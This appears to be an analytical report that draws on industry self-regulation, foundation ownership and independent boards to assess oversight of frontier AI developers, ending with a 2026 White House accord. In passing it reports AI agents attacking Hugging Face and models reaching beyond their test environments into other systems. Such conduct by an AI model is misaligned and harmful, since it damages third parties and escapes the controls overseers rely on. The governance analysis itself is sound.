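*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems that economists expect with a program like this. Companies with poor records may join to benefit from the good name of the others (adverse selection). Companies that join may do less than they promised (moral hazard). Companies that stay out may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

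When King and Lenox studied the association in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), it had the power to expel members but had never expelled one for failing to follow the program. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often restricts how competitors can punish one another, which may have made the association more cautious.

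King and Lenox collected data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The number of companies in the program rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. American plants must report their releases of many toxic chemicals to the government, and King and Lenox gave more weight to the more dangerous chemicals. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far above or below that amount it was.

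Members had higher emissions than similar companies when the program began, and they tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry. This fits adverse selection, but it could also be that dirtier companies needed more help or that members reported their releases more carefully. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies later rushed to join or that clean ones left.

King and Lenox also found no evidence that the program made its members improve faster. In the main comparison, members improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members on the researchers' scale, about a ninth of a standard deviation. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the study.

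The association could still point out that the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half during the period. But after the program began, the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. Perhaps the program helped to reduce pollution by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it, without changing its own members much.

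Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the kind of company that joins. They used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used the pressure a company faced at its other plants. For example, if officials in New Jersey press a company to clean up its plant there, the company may join Responsible Care, since it has to do some of the work anyway. That pressure has little direct effect on the company's plant in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the program. The method would fail if the company used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant as well.

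Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equals roughly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier draft, they found no reduction on average and, under some of their methods, an increase of 7% to 9% in pollution intensity. Neither version supports the claim that Responsible Care made its members cleaner.

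The program did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in the hospital. It estimates that membership prevented about three of these a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. The estimate is uncertain because it passed only a weak test of statistical significance, and a different method gave a reduction of less than one accident per 100 plants. There was no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

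Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for the difference. An explosion damages the company's plant and raises its legal and insurance costs, and managers can prevent some explosions at little expense by paying more attention. Reducing pollution often requires expensive equipment, and the company may gain little from it if the pollution is legal. If they are right, a voluntary program can help a company do what is already in its interest, but is less effective against harm that falls mostly on others. Such harm is also the main problem with leaving AI safety to developers.

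The industry changed the program in response to the criticism. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security program that outsiders would verify. Starting in 2005, members also needed third-party certification.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that this certification did not make members' emissions fall faster than non-members'. An auditor who checks whether a company has a pollution plan can certify a plan that does little to reduce pollution. Frontier developers could have the same problem if evaluators only check whether a company has followed its own safety framework.

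Andrew King nevertheless thinks impartial checks are necessary. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he argues that effective programs also discipline their members through the threat of regulation or pressure from outside organizations. INPO could rely on the NRC for that discipline. Responsible Care's members faced environmental regulators too, but the regulators didn't punish companies for breaking the program's promises.

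### Independent directors

The rise of independent directors tests whether companies will put outsiders above their managers without an industry body organizing it. Independent directors held about 20% of board seats at large listed companies in 1950, 25% in 1970, 60% in 1990 and 75% in 2005, according to legal scholar Jeffrey Gordon's *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950–2005* (2007).

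Most of the increase came before the law or stock exchanges required a majority of independent directors. From 1978, the New York Stock Exchange required listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, but a company could satisfy that rule with only a few outsiders. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which led to stricter rules for audit committees. In 2003, the exchanges began to require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, which most large companies already had.

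The companies weren't acting entirely freely, though. In the 1970s, regulators pressed companies to strengthen their boards after a series of bribery scandals. In the 1980s, hostile bidders threatened to buy badly run companies, and Delaware's courts were more likely to accept a board's resistance to a bid if independent directors had approved it. A chief executive who gave outsiders more seats could therefore become harder to remove. Large investors, such as pension funds, later pressed for independent boards too.

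Gordon thinks two deeper changes made outsiders more useful. Companies increasingly aimed to make money for their shareholders, and share prices became a better guide to how well they were doing it. An outsider doesn't know the business as well as a manager, but she can see that the share price has fallen and ask why.

That advantage would help little with AI safety. Directors can't reliably judge from a share price whether a model might help someone build a weapon, and the price may fall because they have delayed the model to find out.

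The economist Michael Weisbach found in *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (1988) that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely than others to replace a chief executive after poor performance. That is an important decision that managers are unlikely to make against themselves. But Gordon found no convincing evidence that companies with more independent directors performed better overall.

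Enron shows that a board can fail to provide oversight even when most of its directors come from outside the company. Although the directors had the legal power to refuse, they waived Enron's code of conduct so that its chief financial officer could run partnerships that did business with the company. Those partnerships helped hide Enron's losses before it collapsed in 2001.

Companies accepted independent directors because shareholders, courts and bidders could reward them for doing so or penalize them for refusing. People an AI model might harm have no such leverage.

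### Did stronger risk officers make banks safer?

Banks provide better evidence on whether dividing authority within a company changes how much risk it takes. A trader may earn a large bonus from a gamble that later ruins the bank, so banks employ a chief risk officer to measure and limit such risks. But if the officer has little standing, the traders and the chief executive may ignore her.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured the strength of risk management at more than 70 of the largest American bank holding companies. Their index combined whether the bank had a chief risk officer with executive rank, whether the officer was among its best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They used pay as a rough sign of the officer's influence. The index also included the experience of the board's risk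 committee and how often it met.

Banks with higher risk management scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns, and lower tail risk during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as a bank's average share price loss on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, banks with stronger risk management one year also tended to have lower tail risk the next.

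A careful chief executive may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, in which case the officer may get credit for the chief executive's caution. But a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a better officer to manage them, which would make her look less effective than she is.

Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by following the same banks over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences, such as one bank always having been more conservative than another. This method can't fully rule out that something else led a bank both to become more cautious and to strengthen its risk officer. Their findings are good evidence that strong internal checks and lower risk go together, but weaker evidence that appointing a powerful officer will restrain a reckless chief executive.

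Frontier developers can still learn from the study's findings about rank. Outsiders can't tell from the title of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, whether the officer can win an argument with the chief executive. The officer's pay, access to the board and protection from dismissal would be more informative. But even a strong bank risk officer mainly protects the bank from its own losses.

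### Which of these conditions does frontier AI have?

INPO and Responsible Care began for similar reasons but produced very different evidence of success. Five conditions may help explain why. The table also includes independent directors, whose rise depended less on joint action, and frontier AI as of late 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Independent directors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
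| Shared liability | Yes, through accident premiums | Shared reputation only | Little | Shared reputation only |
| Few members | Yes, 27 in 2007 | No, about 180 around 2000 | No, thousands of companies | Yes, if followers are left out |
| Visible performance | Yes, to inspectors and other chief executives | Emissions yes, compliance mostly no | Names yes, real independence often no | Only partly |
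| Sanctions | Peer pressure, premiums, possible loss of insurance | Expulsion, but not used by 2000 | Investor pressure, later exchange rules | No common sanction |
| Regulator ready to step in | Yes, able to shut a plant | Yes, but not to enforce the code | Yes, increasingly | Partly |

Two industries are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, especially since nuclear operators had all five. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and don't belong to the group they are judging. Peach Bottom fits this idea well, since INPO understood what was wrong with the plant and the NRC had the authority to close it.

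Frontier developers share a reputation to some extent, because an accident at one could lead to stricter laws for all of them. But they don't pay for each other's accidents, and they may gain customers when a rival's reputation suffers. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI. Nuclear operators had more to lose from each other's accidents and usually couldn't take each other's customers.

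The small number of leading AI developers is more promising. Their chief executives could meet in one room, as the nuclear executives did, and each would notice if another stayed away. But INPO included every American nuclear operator, whereas an agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would leave out companies that could catch up while those three waited. Some of the excluded companies are in China, beyond the reach of an American regulator.

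Safety performance is much harder to observe at AI companies than at nuclear plants. Nuclear operators can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation, but AI companies have no agreed way to tell whether a model is safe. OpenAI even took a week to realize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Shared inspections would also have to protect trade secrets. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, American officials considered whether offshore drilling needed a body like INPO. Michael Bromwich, who led the agency that regulated drilling, warned that companies might not want inspections to reveal confidential technology to competitors. Nuclear plants use relatively similar technology, and their owners had less to lose by showing it to one another. An AI company would be foolish to let a rival's engineers inspect its best unreleased model, so its inspectors would probably have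 to come from independent organizations.

Frontier developers also face no common penalty for refusing oversight. No insurer is known to require them to accept inspections, and insurance may be an unreliable substitute for regulation because insurers may refuse to cover the worst accidents at any price. Large customers or the companies that supply computing power could demand inspections instead, but some of those suppliers have invested in the developers, and Google also competes with them.

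Governments can already apply some pressure, but a large developer has far less to fear from the fines in California's frontier AI law than a nuclear operator has from an order to close its plant. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could develop better tests, but it would need to control something a member can't easily do without in order to discipline that member.

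## What happened to single firms that gave power to an independent body?

Nuclear operators answered to an institute their whole industry had set up. When a company acts alone in giving power to an independent body, only its own legal arrangements hold it to that decision. Several founders gave their companies to foundations, some of which have kept control for more than a century. Unilever and Rupert Murdoch promised independent directors in order to buy businesses, and those directors proved weaker than they looked. The accounting firm EY tried to split itself in two, but insiders who objected to the terms stopped the split.

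### Companies owned by foundations

A foundation is a nonprofit with no owners. Its board runs it for the purposes its founder set. If a foundation holds most of a company's votes, it can replace the company's directors.

An early example is the Carl Zeiss Foundation, which the physicist Ernst Abbe created in 1889. Abbe was a partner in Zeiss's optical company in Jena, Germany, and in 1891 he gave the foundation his share of the business, though he continued to help run the company. The foundation survived two world wars and the division of Germany, when the eastern half of the business became state property. It still owns all of Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott, and its statute forbids it to sell them.

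J. C. Jacobsen, who founded the Danish brewer Carlsberg, left it to a foundation he had set up in 1876 to support science. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters picks the foundation's directors from its own members, so the brewery's managers can't choose the people who control them. In 2007 the foundation changed its charter so that it could own less than half of Carlsberg's capital while keeping most of the votes. That let Carlsberg raise money for a large takeover by issuing new shares.

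Ikea, Bosch, Rolex and the Tata group also ultimately belong to foundations, according to Thomsen and Kavadis in *Enterprise Foundations*. Denmark has the most experience with such foundations. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 there, about 400 of which own economically significant companies. Those companies make up about 10% of the country's private business.

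Economists expected foundation-owned companies to do badly. The foundation's directors don't profit personally from the business, so they have less reason to watch its managers closely. The company may also run short of capital, because the foundation could lose control if the company sold many new shares. But *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) points out that an owner with a long time horizon may suit companies that spend heavily on research, if they can raise the money.

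Foundation-owned companies have done better than that theory predicted. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) reports that Danish companies with foundation owners changed hands less often than others, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment. These companies commonly earn about as much as others, but they grow more slowly and take less risk.

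Thomsen and his colleagues also found that these companies replace their managers less often. That could mean the foundations are patient, or that they tolerate poor managers for too long.

There is some evidence that foundation-owned companies treat outsiders better. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of companies in 28 countries that found foundation-owned ones scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. But such ratings depend partly on what companies publish about themselves, and "foundation-owned" can be a loose term. Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* describes research presented by Thomsen in which a foundation needed only to be the largest owner and hold at least 10% of the votes, which is usually too few to dismiss anyone.

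The survival figures probably overstate how much foundation ownership helps companies last. Founders usually give away companies that have already succeeded, so few foundations own a business that fails in its first years. Suppose half of all companies fail within ten years, and founders only donate companies that are at least ten years old. Even if foundations made no difference, a company with a foundation owner would be twice as likely as an ordinary start-up to survive to age forty. Researchers can compare companies of the same age and size, but they can't easily measure whatever made a founder confident that his company would outlast him.

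Famous examples make this problem worse, since people study Zeiss and Carlsberg because they lasted. Foundations can also decide to sell. In 2002 the trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company, but backed down after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court. Foundations that own companies fund some of the research on the subject. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes one project funded this way.

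### Novo Nordisk's owner replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns just over a quarter of the drug company Novo Nordisk but controls 77% of the votes. In 2025, the Foundation and the company's board disagreed about what to do after Novo Nordisk had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for obesity drugs.

The board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep most of the existing ones, while the Foundation wanted a more thorough change. In a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the board said it had considered the Foundation's majority of the votes and decided to call a shareholders' meeting to elect new directors. According to Novo Nordisk (2025), seven of the 12 directors, including the chair, did not stand again. On November 14, shareholders elected the Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the company's board.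 Asianet Newsable called the outcome unsurprising, given the Foundation's votes.

The dispute took less than a month from the announcement to the vote, and the Foundation didn't need to go to court. Novo Nordisk's staff had less reason to revolt than OpenAI's did in 2023, because the Foundation was replacing directors, not a popular chief executive. Staff who quit also could not have taken the company's factories and drug patents with them.

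The Foundation used its power because the business was in trouble, not to protect the public from a dangerous product. It gets most of its income from the companies it owns, so a slump in sales also leaves it less money for science grants. OpenAI's Foundation is in a similar position. Its stake in OpenAI gives it money that managers can't easily take away, but the stake is worth more if OpenAI's models sell well.

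Sørensen now chairs both the Foundation and the company it is supposed to oversee. According to BioSpace, he plans to stay for two or three years and told investors that the Foundation doesn't want this kind of governance in the future. Until he leaves, the Foundation will be judging decisions that its chair helped make. OpenAI's Foundation is in a similar position because it shares directors with the company it oversees.

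### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

In 2000, Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company known for its political campaigns, and agreed to keep a separate board to protect the company's "social mission". The *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), a court filing by the company's co-founder, includes the full merger agreement.

The agreement gave this board 11 seats. Seven belonged to independent directors, who nominated their own successors, and Unilever had to elect their nominees. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to. Unilever could choose only one director, apart from the chief executive, who also had a seat. An outside firm chose the other two.

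The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving an advertisement or licensing the company's name, if a majority reasonably judged that this would damage the brand's essential character. Unilever controlled the finances and operations, and made the final decision on the annual business plan. It also appointed and dismissed the chief executive, after consulting a committee of the board.

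For about 20 years, both sides mostly accepted this arrangement. The independent directors claim that they kept a Vermont factory open, resisted cheaper ingredients and kept genetically modified ones out of the ice cream. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), filed jointly with the directors, quotes a former chief counsel of Unilever as saying that the board would never go away and that "it isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

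The arrangement became expensive for Unilever in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several US states sold their Unilever investments in response. The next year, Unilever sold the rights to the brand in Israel and the West Bank to Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, so that sales could continue. Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue, but Unilever replied that the deal had already closed.

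A judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled that December. According to the independent directors, Unilever again promised to respect the board's authority, and agreed to give $5 million to organizations the board's chair would choose and pay $20 million to a company that supports Palestinian farmers. But Zinger kept the rights, so the directors lost the decision they had gone to court to defend.

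Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of stopping the company four times from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. The board also alleged that Unilever had threatened to dismantle it and sue its members, according to Fortune (2024). It later accused Unilever of blocking criticism of Donald Trump and pushing out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with the board. It claims that a Unilever executive had told Stever, "You need to fix your board." Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

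In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum soon introduced a code of conduct and a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors, which also counted their past service. The limit forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January, six of the eight board members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

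The 2000 agreement set no limit on how many one-year terms a director could serve. Magnum argues that the directors had become "ineligible" and that it acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026). The former directors reply that disqualifying someone is just another way of removing them. If Magnum is right, a rule against removing directors gives them little protection when the owner can change the eligibility rules.

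### Who could enforce the promise?

On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that these concerned Ben & Jerry's political activism. Castel ruled that the independent directors and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity the company funds, had no right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf. He did not decide whether Unilever had censored anyone.

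Ben & Jerry's 2000 agreement with Unilever names the outsiders who may enforce particular promises. For example, two directors together could sue over wages and jobs in Vermont, and Unilever would pay their legal costs if they acted in good faith. Individual directors could sue if Unilever broke the rules on appointing and removing them. But the agreement names no outsider to enforce the board's powers over the social mission and the brand, which apparently left Ben & Jerry's to defend those powers against its owner, Unilever.

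Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, reports that the directors can still pursue several claims about money and control of the company. But even if they won, the ruling would come years after the board tried to speak about events then in the news. Similarly, a ruling for an AI safety committee would usually be too late if it came after the model's release.

The board's charitable arm had no secure funding either. The 2000 agreement guaranteed donations for ten years, starting at $1.1 million a year. After that, the company had to continue them only while Unilever found the Foundation's work reasonably acceptable. The Foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years, but joined the lawsuit in 2026, saying that Magnum had stopped funding it (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). By July it warned that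 its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). In August Magnum signaled that it wanted to replace the Foundation.

Magnum also has a case, because a board that chooses its own members and has no term limits can become closed to outsiders. In court filings in September, Magnum accused Mittal of appointing friends, abusing colleagues and steering about $350,000 from the Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture* (News India Times) reports that her lawyer called this an attempt to intimidate her. *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a California judge indicated in October that he was unlikely to dismiss her defamation claim against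 Unilever.

Ben & Jerry's still campaigns on political issues. Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026) lists recent campaigns on immigration enforcement and voting rights, and one attacking "fascism". These campaigns show that Magnum tolerates a good deal of activism, but the independent board existed so that the company could take up causes its owner would rather avoid.

The company named three new directors in August, and by late October the board had five members. Cohen argues that these appointments were improper. He and Greenfield are exploring a plan to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares, but Magnum says Ben & Jerry's isn't for sale. According to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*, Cohen admits he can only try to increase public pressure on Magnum to sell.

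### The independent directors of The Times

When Rupert Murdoch bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* of London in 1981, many people feared that he would dictate what the papers printed. To avoid a full competition inquiry into the purchase, he made similar promises to the British government. Independent national directors would have to approve the appointment or dismissal of either paper's editor, and nobody could join them without the consent of those already serving.

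The promise looked stronger than the one Unilever later made, because a minister had made it a condition of the sale and breaking it was a crime. It was first tested about a year later, in March 1982, when Murdoch asked Harold Evans, the editor of *The Times*, to resign. Evans refused at first, because only the independent directors could approve his dismissal. But his deputy and other senior colleagues had turned against him, and he resigned after about a week.

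Evans resigned, so the directors never had to vote on whether to dismiss him. They then approved his deputy as his successor. The undertakings protected an editor from formal dismissal, but his job could still become unbearable once the owner and much of his senior staff wanted him gone. A safety officer whom only a board can dismiss might be pushed to resign in the same way.

The directors did use their power in 2013, when they declined for months to confirm Murdoch's choices to edit the two papers because they worried that he planned to merge the papers. Both men worked as acting editors until the directors eventually confirmed them. In 2022 the government released Murdoch's company from the undertakings that legally bound it to respect the directors' power. The directors had no say in that decision.

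### EY's plan to split itself

EY audits companies' accounts and also sells consulting. An auditor may go easy on a company that buys a lot of consulting from the same firm, so rules stop EY from selling many services to companies it audits. In September 2022 its leaders backed a plan, called Project Everest, to turn most of the consulting business into a separate listed company, though no regulator had ordered them to. They expected the consultants to win clients the rules had kept them from serving, and thousands of partners to receive large payouts.

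EY is a network of national partnerships, and its global leaders couldn't impose the split on them. The American firm, which brought in about 40% of EY's revenue, objected to how the plan divided the tax business. Its auditors didn't want to lose tax experts whose work they relied on and whose fees helped support the firm. In April 2023 the American leaders refused to go ahead, and EY abandoned the plan after spending about $600 million on it.

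EY's Project Everest is only indirect evidence about dividing control, because it would not have given an outsider a veto. But it shows how hard it is to restructure a rich company when the people inside it must agree. EY's American leaders already had a veto, which can block a reform as easily as a reckless decision, and they used it to protect their own business.

Accounting firms have gone further under pressure from regulators. Around 2000, Arthur Levitt, chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, pressed them to separate auditing from consulting. EY sold its consulting business in 2000, KPMG took its own public in 2001, and PwC sold its to IBM in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Deloitte also planned a split but called it off in 2003. The firms that left consulting later built new consulting businesses, since nothing permanently barred them from it.

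In 2020, after several corporate collapses, Britain's accounting regulator asked the four largest firms to run their British audit practices separately, with their own accounts and boards that include independent members. All four agreed and separated their practices, knowing that legislators might otherwise force them to split completely. EY was the only firm to try a more ambitious separation, and its plan failed.

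### What made some arrangements last?

These cases are too few to prove much, and they aren't a random sample. The foundations are famous because they survived, and Ben & Jerry's because its board ended up in court. Contracts that companies honored or broke without publicity are much harder to find. The table applies the four tests to the bodies that held power. It leaves out EY, which never created such a body.

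| Body | Who picks its members | What it learns | What it can block | Who can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations | A scientific academy (Carlsberg), mostly the existing board (Novo Nordisk) | What the directors they elect tell them | Almost anything, by replacing the company's directors | The foundation's own board, under state supervision |
| Ben & Jerry's board | Its own members, until the owner changed the rules | Largely what the chief executive passes on | Products, marketing and use of the name, on paper | The owner, unless a court stops it |
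| The *Times* directors | The owner, with existing directors' consent | What the owner and editors tell them | Appointing and dismissing editors | The government |

**Shares have given independent bodies more power than contracts have.** The Novo Nordisk Foundation got its way by voting its shares, while the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who relied on a contract, had to persuade a judge that they were allowed to bring a complaint. In this respect, the shares held by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are better protection than a policy or service agreement, because they carry the right to choose directors. But Anthropic's founders also hold special shares, whereas no other shareholder in Novo Nordisk has enough votes to outvote its Foundation.

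Having its own money helps an independent body survive a dispute with the company. The Danish foundations own assets that a company's managers can't take back, while the Ben & Jerry's Foundation depended on annual payments from the company it was criticizing. Meta's Oversight Board falls in between because its trust is irrevocable but will eventually run out. Owning part of the business provides the most durable income, but it also gives the body a reason to dislike delays.

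An independent body seems to need control over its own membership, but that control is not enough. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had it in writing for 25 years, and lost it when the owner changed the eligibility rules. Carlsberg's foundation is safer because an academy with no stake in the brewery chooses the foundation's members. No frontier developer is known to let an outside institution choose the members of a body that can stop a release.

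How an arrangement began may matter as much as its wording. Abbe and Jacobsen gave their companies away, so no later owner had paid for control that a foundation withheld. Unilever and Murdoch accepted limits because they wanted to buy something. After the purchase, they lost some control each time the limits were used and gained nothing new in return. Google was also making a concession as a buyer when it promised DeepMind's founders an ethics board. The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic began more like Abbe's and Jacobsen's gifts, but the founders stayed in charge and then brought in investors who paid for a share of the profits.

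## What changes when a government asks for independent committees?

On September 29, 2026, executives of six American technology companies signed a document with President Donald Trump that endorses independent board committees to oversee AI safety. The document has no legal force and doesn't call for committees that can stop a release. But a company that gives a committee that power risks less if its rivals do the same, so asking several companies at once might lead them to accept a veto that none would accept alone.

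### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits on one page. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which is best known for the chips that AI companies use. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that developers should have under the accord:

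1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

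In Fama and Jensen's terms, the last three layers are monitoring. The accord doesn't provide for ratification, so nobody has to approve a plan before it goes ahead.

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. But the companies weren't signing to avoid a federal law. Trump opposed one, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on the subject "elusive", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI had been in a weaker position in 2025, when it negotiated with two attorneys general who could have taken it to court.

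AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* complains that the accord asks for less than any of the signatories had publicly demanded. That is true of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had called for stronger oversight. But Huang had argued that companies should solve safety problems themselves, without regulation that could slow them down, and Zuckerberg had rejected common safety standards. An accord that all six would sign could ask only for what the least willing of them would accept.

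### What the accord leaves open

The words "we believe each company should implement" introduce the four layers. A former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The companies use the firmer word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

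The accord does not define an independent director. A Meta director could have no other ties to the company and still owe the seat to Zuckerberg.

It's also unclear what the committee can do. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the accord doesn't prescribe what the committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. A committee that has to ensure the company fixes a problem could argue that it must be able to delay the model's launch until then. Managers could reply that they will fix the problem afterward.

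Companies may also choose and pay their own auditors, regardless of the auditors' qualifications or methods. The rules for financial accounts are stricter. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, listed companies' audit committees, not their managers, have had to hire and oversee the outside accountants. The accord could have given the new committees the same responsibility for AI auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. She identifies a real gap, though her firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from strict rules about who may do them.

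The companies don't have to publish what the auditors find, so outsiders may learn only that an audit took place and perhaps that the company was satisfied with it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no federal agency supervises it and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. The promise might still matter in court, because a state could accuse a company of misleading consumers if it falsely claimed that an independent auditor had approved its controls. California has accused OpenAI of misleading consumers about its precautions. A company can reduce the risk of such accusations by saying as little as possible about its controls.

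### The deadlines set in December

The accord had no dates until December 3, when members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it owns. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, summarizes the White House's statement on what the companies would do.

By December 31, 2026, each company would:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models;
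- announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into other computer systems unexpectedly.

By January 31, 2027, each would:

- have minimum internal standards for these controls;
- have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance with the accord.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The dates make part of the agreement testable, since anyone can ask in January which auditor a company has hired. But the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim to" have their committees meet. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the companies must hire an auditor by the end of December but have no deadline for finishing an audit.

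The auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have no agreed standards to measure a company against. A committee that meets only to review compliance with the accord could accurately confirm in an afternoon that the company has a team, an auditor and a committee, without discussing any of its models.

Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force has asked a council of presidential science advisers to study three kinds of risk, one of which is "model control and accountability". The task force has to report by about the middle of February. By then the new committees would have met at most once, so their record would give the task force little evidence of whether they work.

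### What the signatories already had

AI Central claims that all six signatories already operated all four layers, but gives no evidence. The public record of their board committees doesn't support the claim.

| Signatory | Board committee for AI safety, as publicly known | Who elects the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, and it can halt a release | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Yes, but with no known power to halt a release | The trust elects four, and the founders can elect three |
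| Google | None known | Mainly its two founders, through a joint majority of votes |
| Meta | None known | Mainly Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX (xAI) | None known | Mainly Musk |
| Nvidia | None known | Shareholders, with one vote per share |

OpenAI has added the most since September. It announced its four embedded assessments in November and linked them to the accord. These assessments meet only part of the third layer, because none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI's committee already had more power than the accord calls for.

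Anthropic had a safety and risk committee by the time it listed its shares in November, though it's unclear whether the committee existed before the accord. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the signing, so the accord can't have prompted that promise.

None of the other four companies is publicly known to have formed a new board committee, and the news reports on the December meeting name no auditor that any of them had hired. Google's AGI Futures Council doesn't count as an independent committee because it includes managers.

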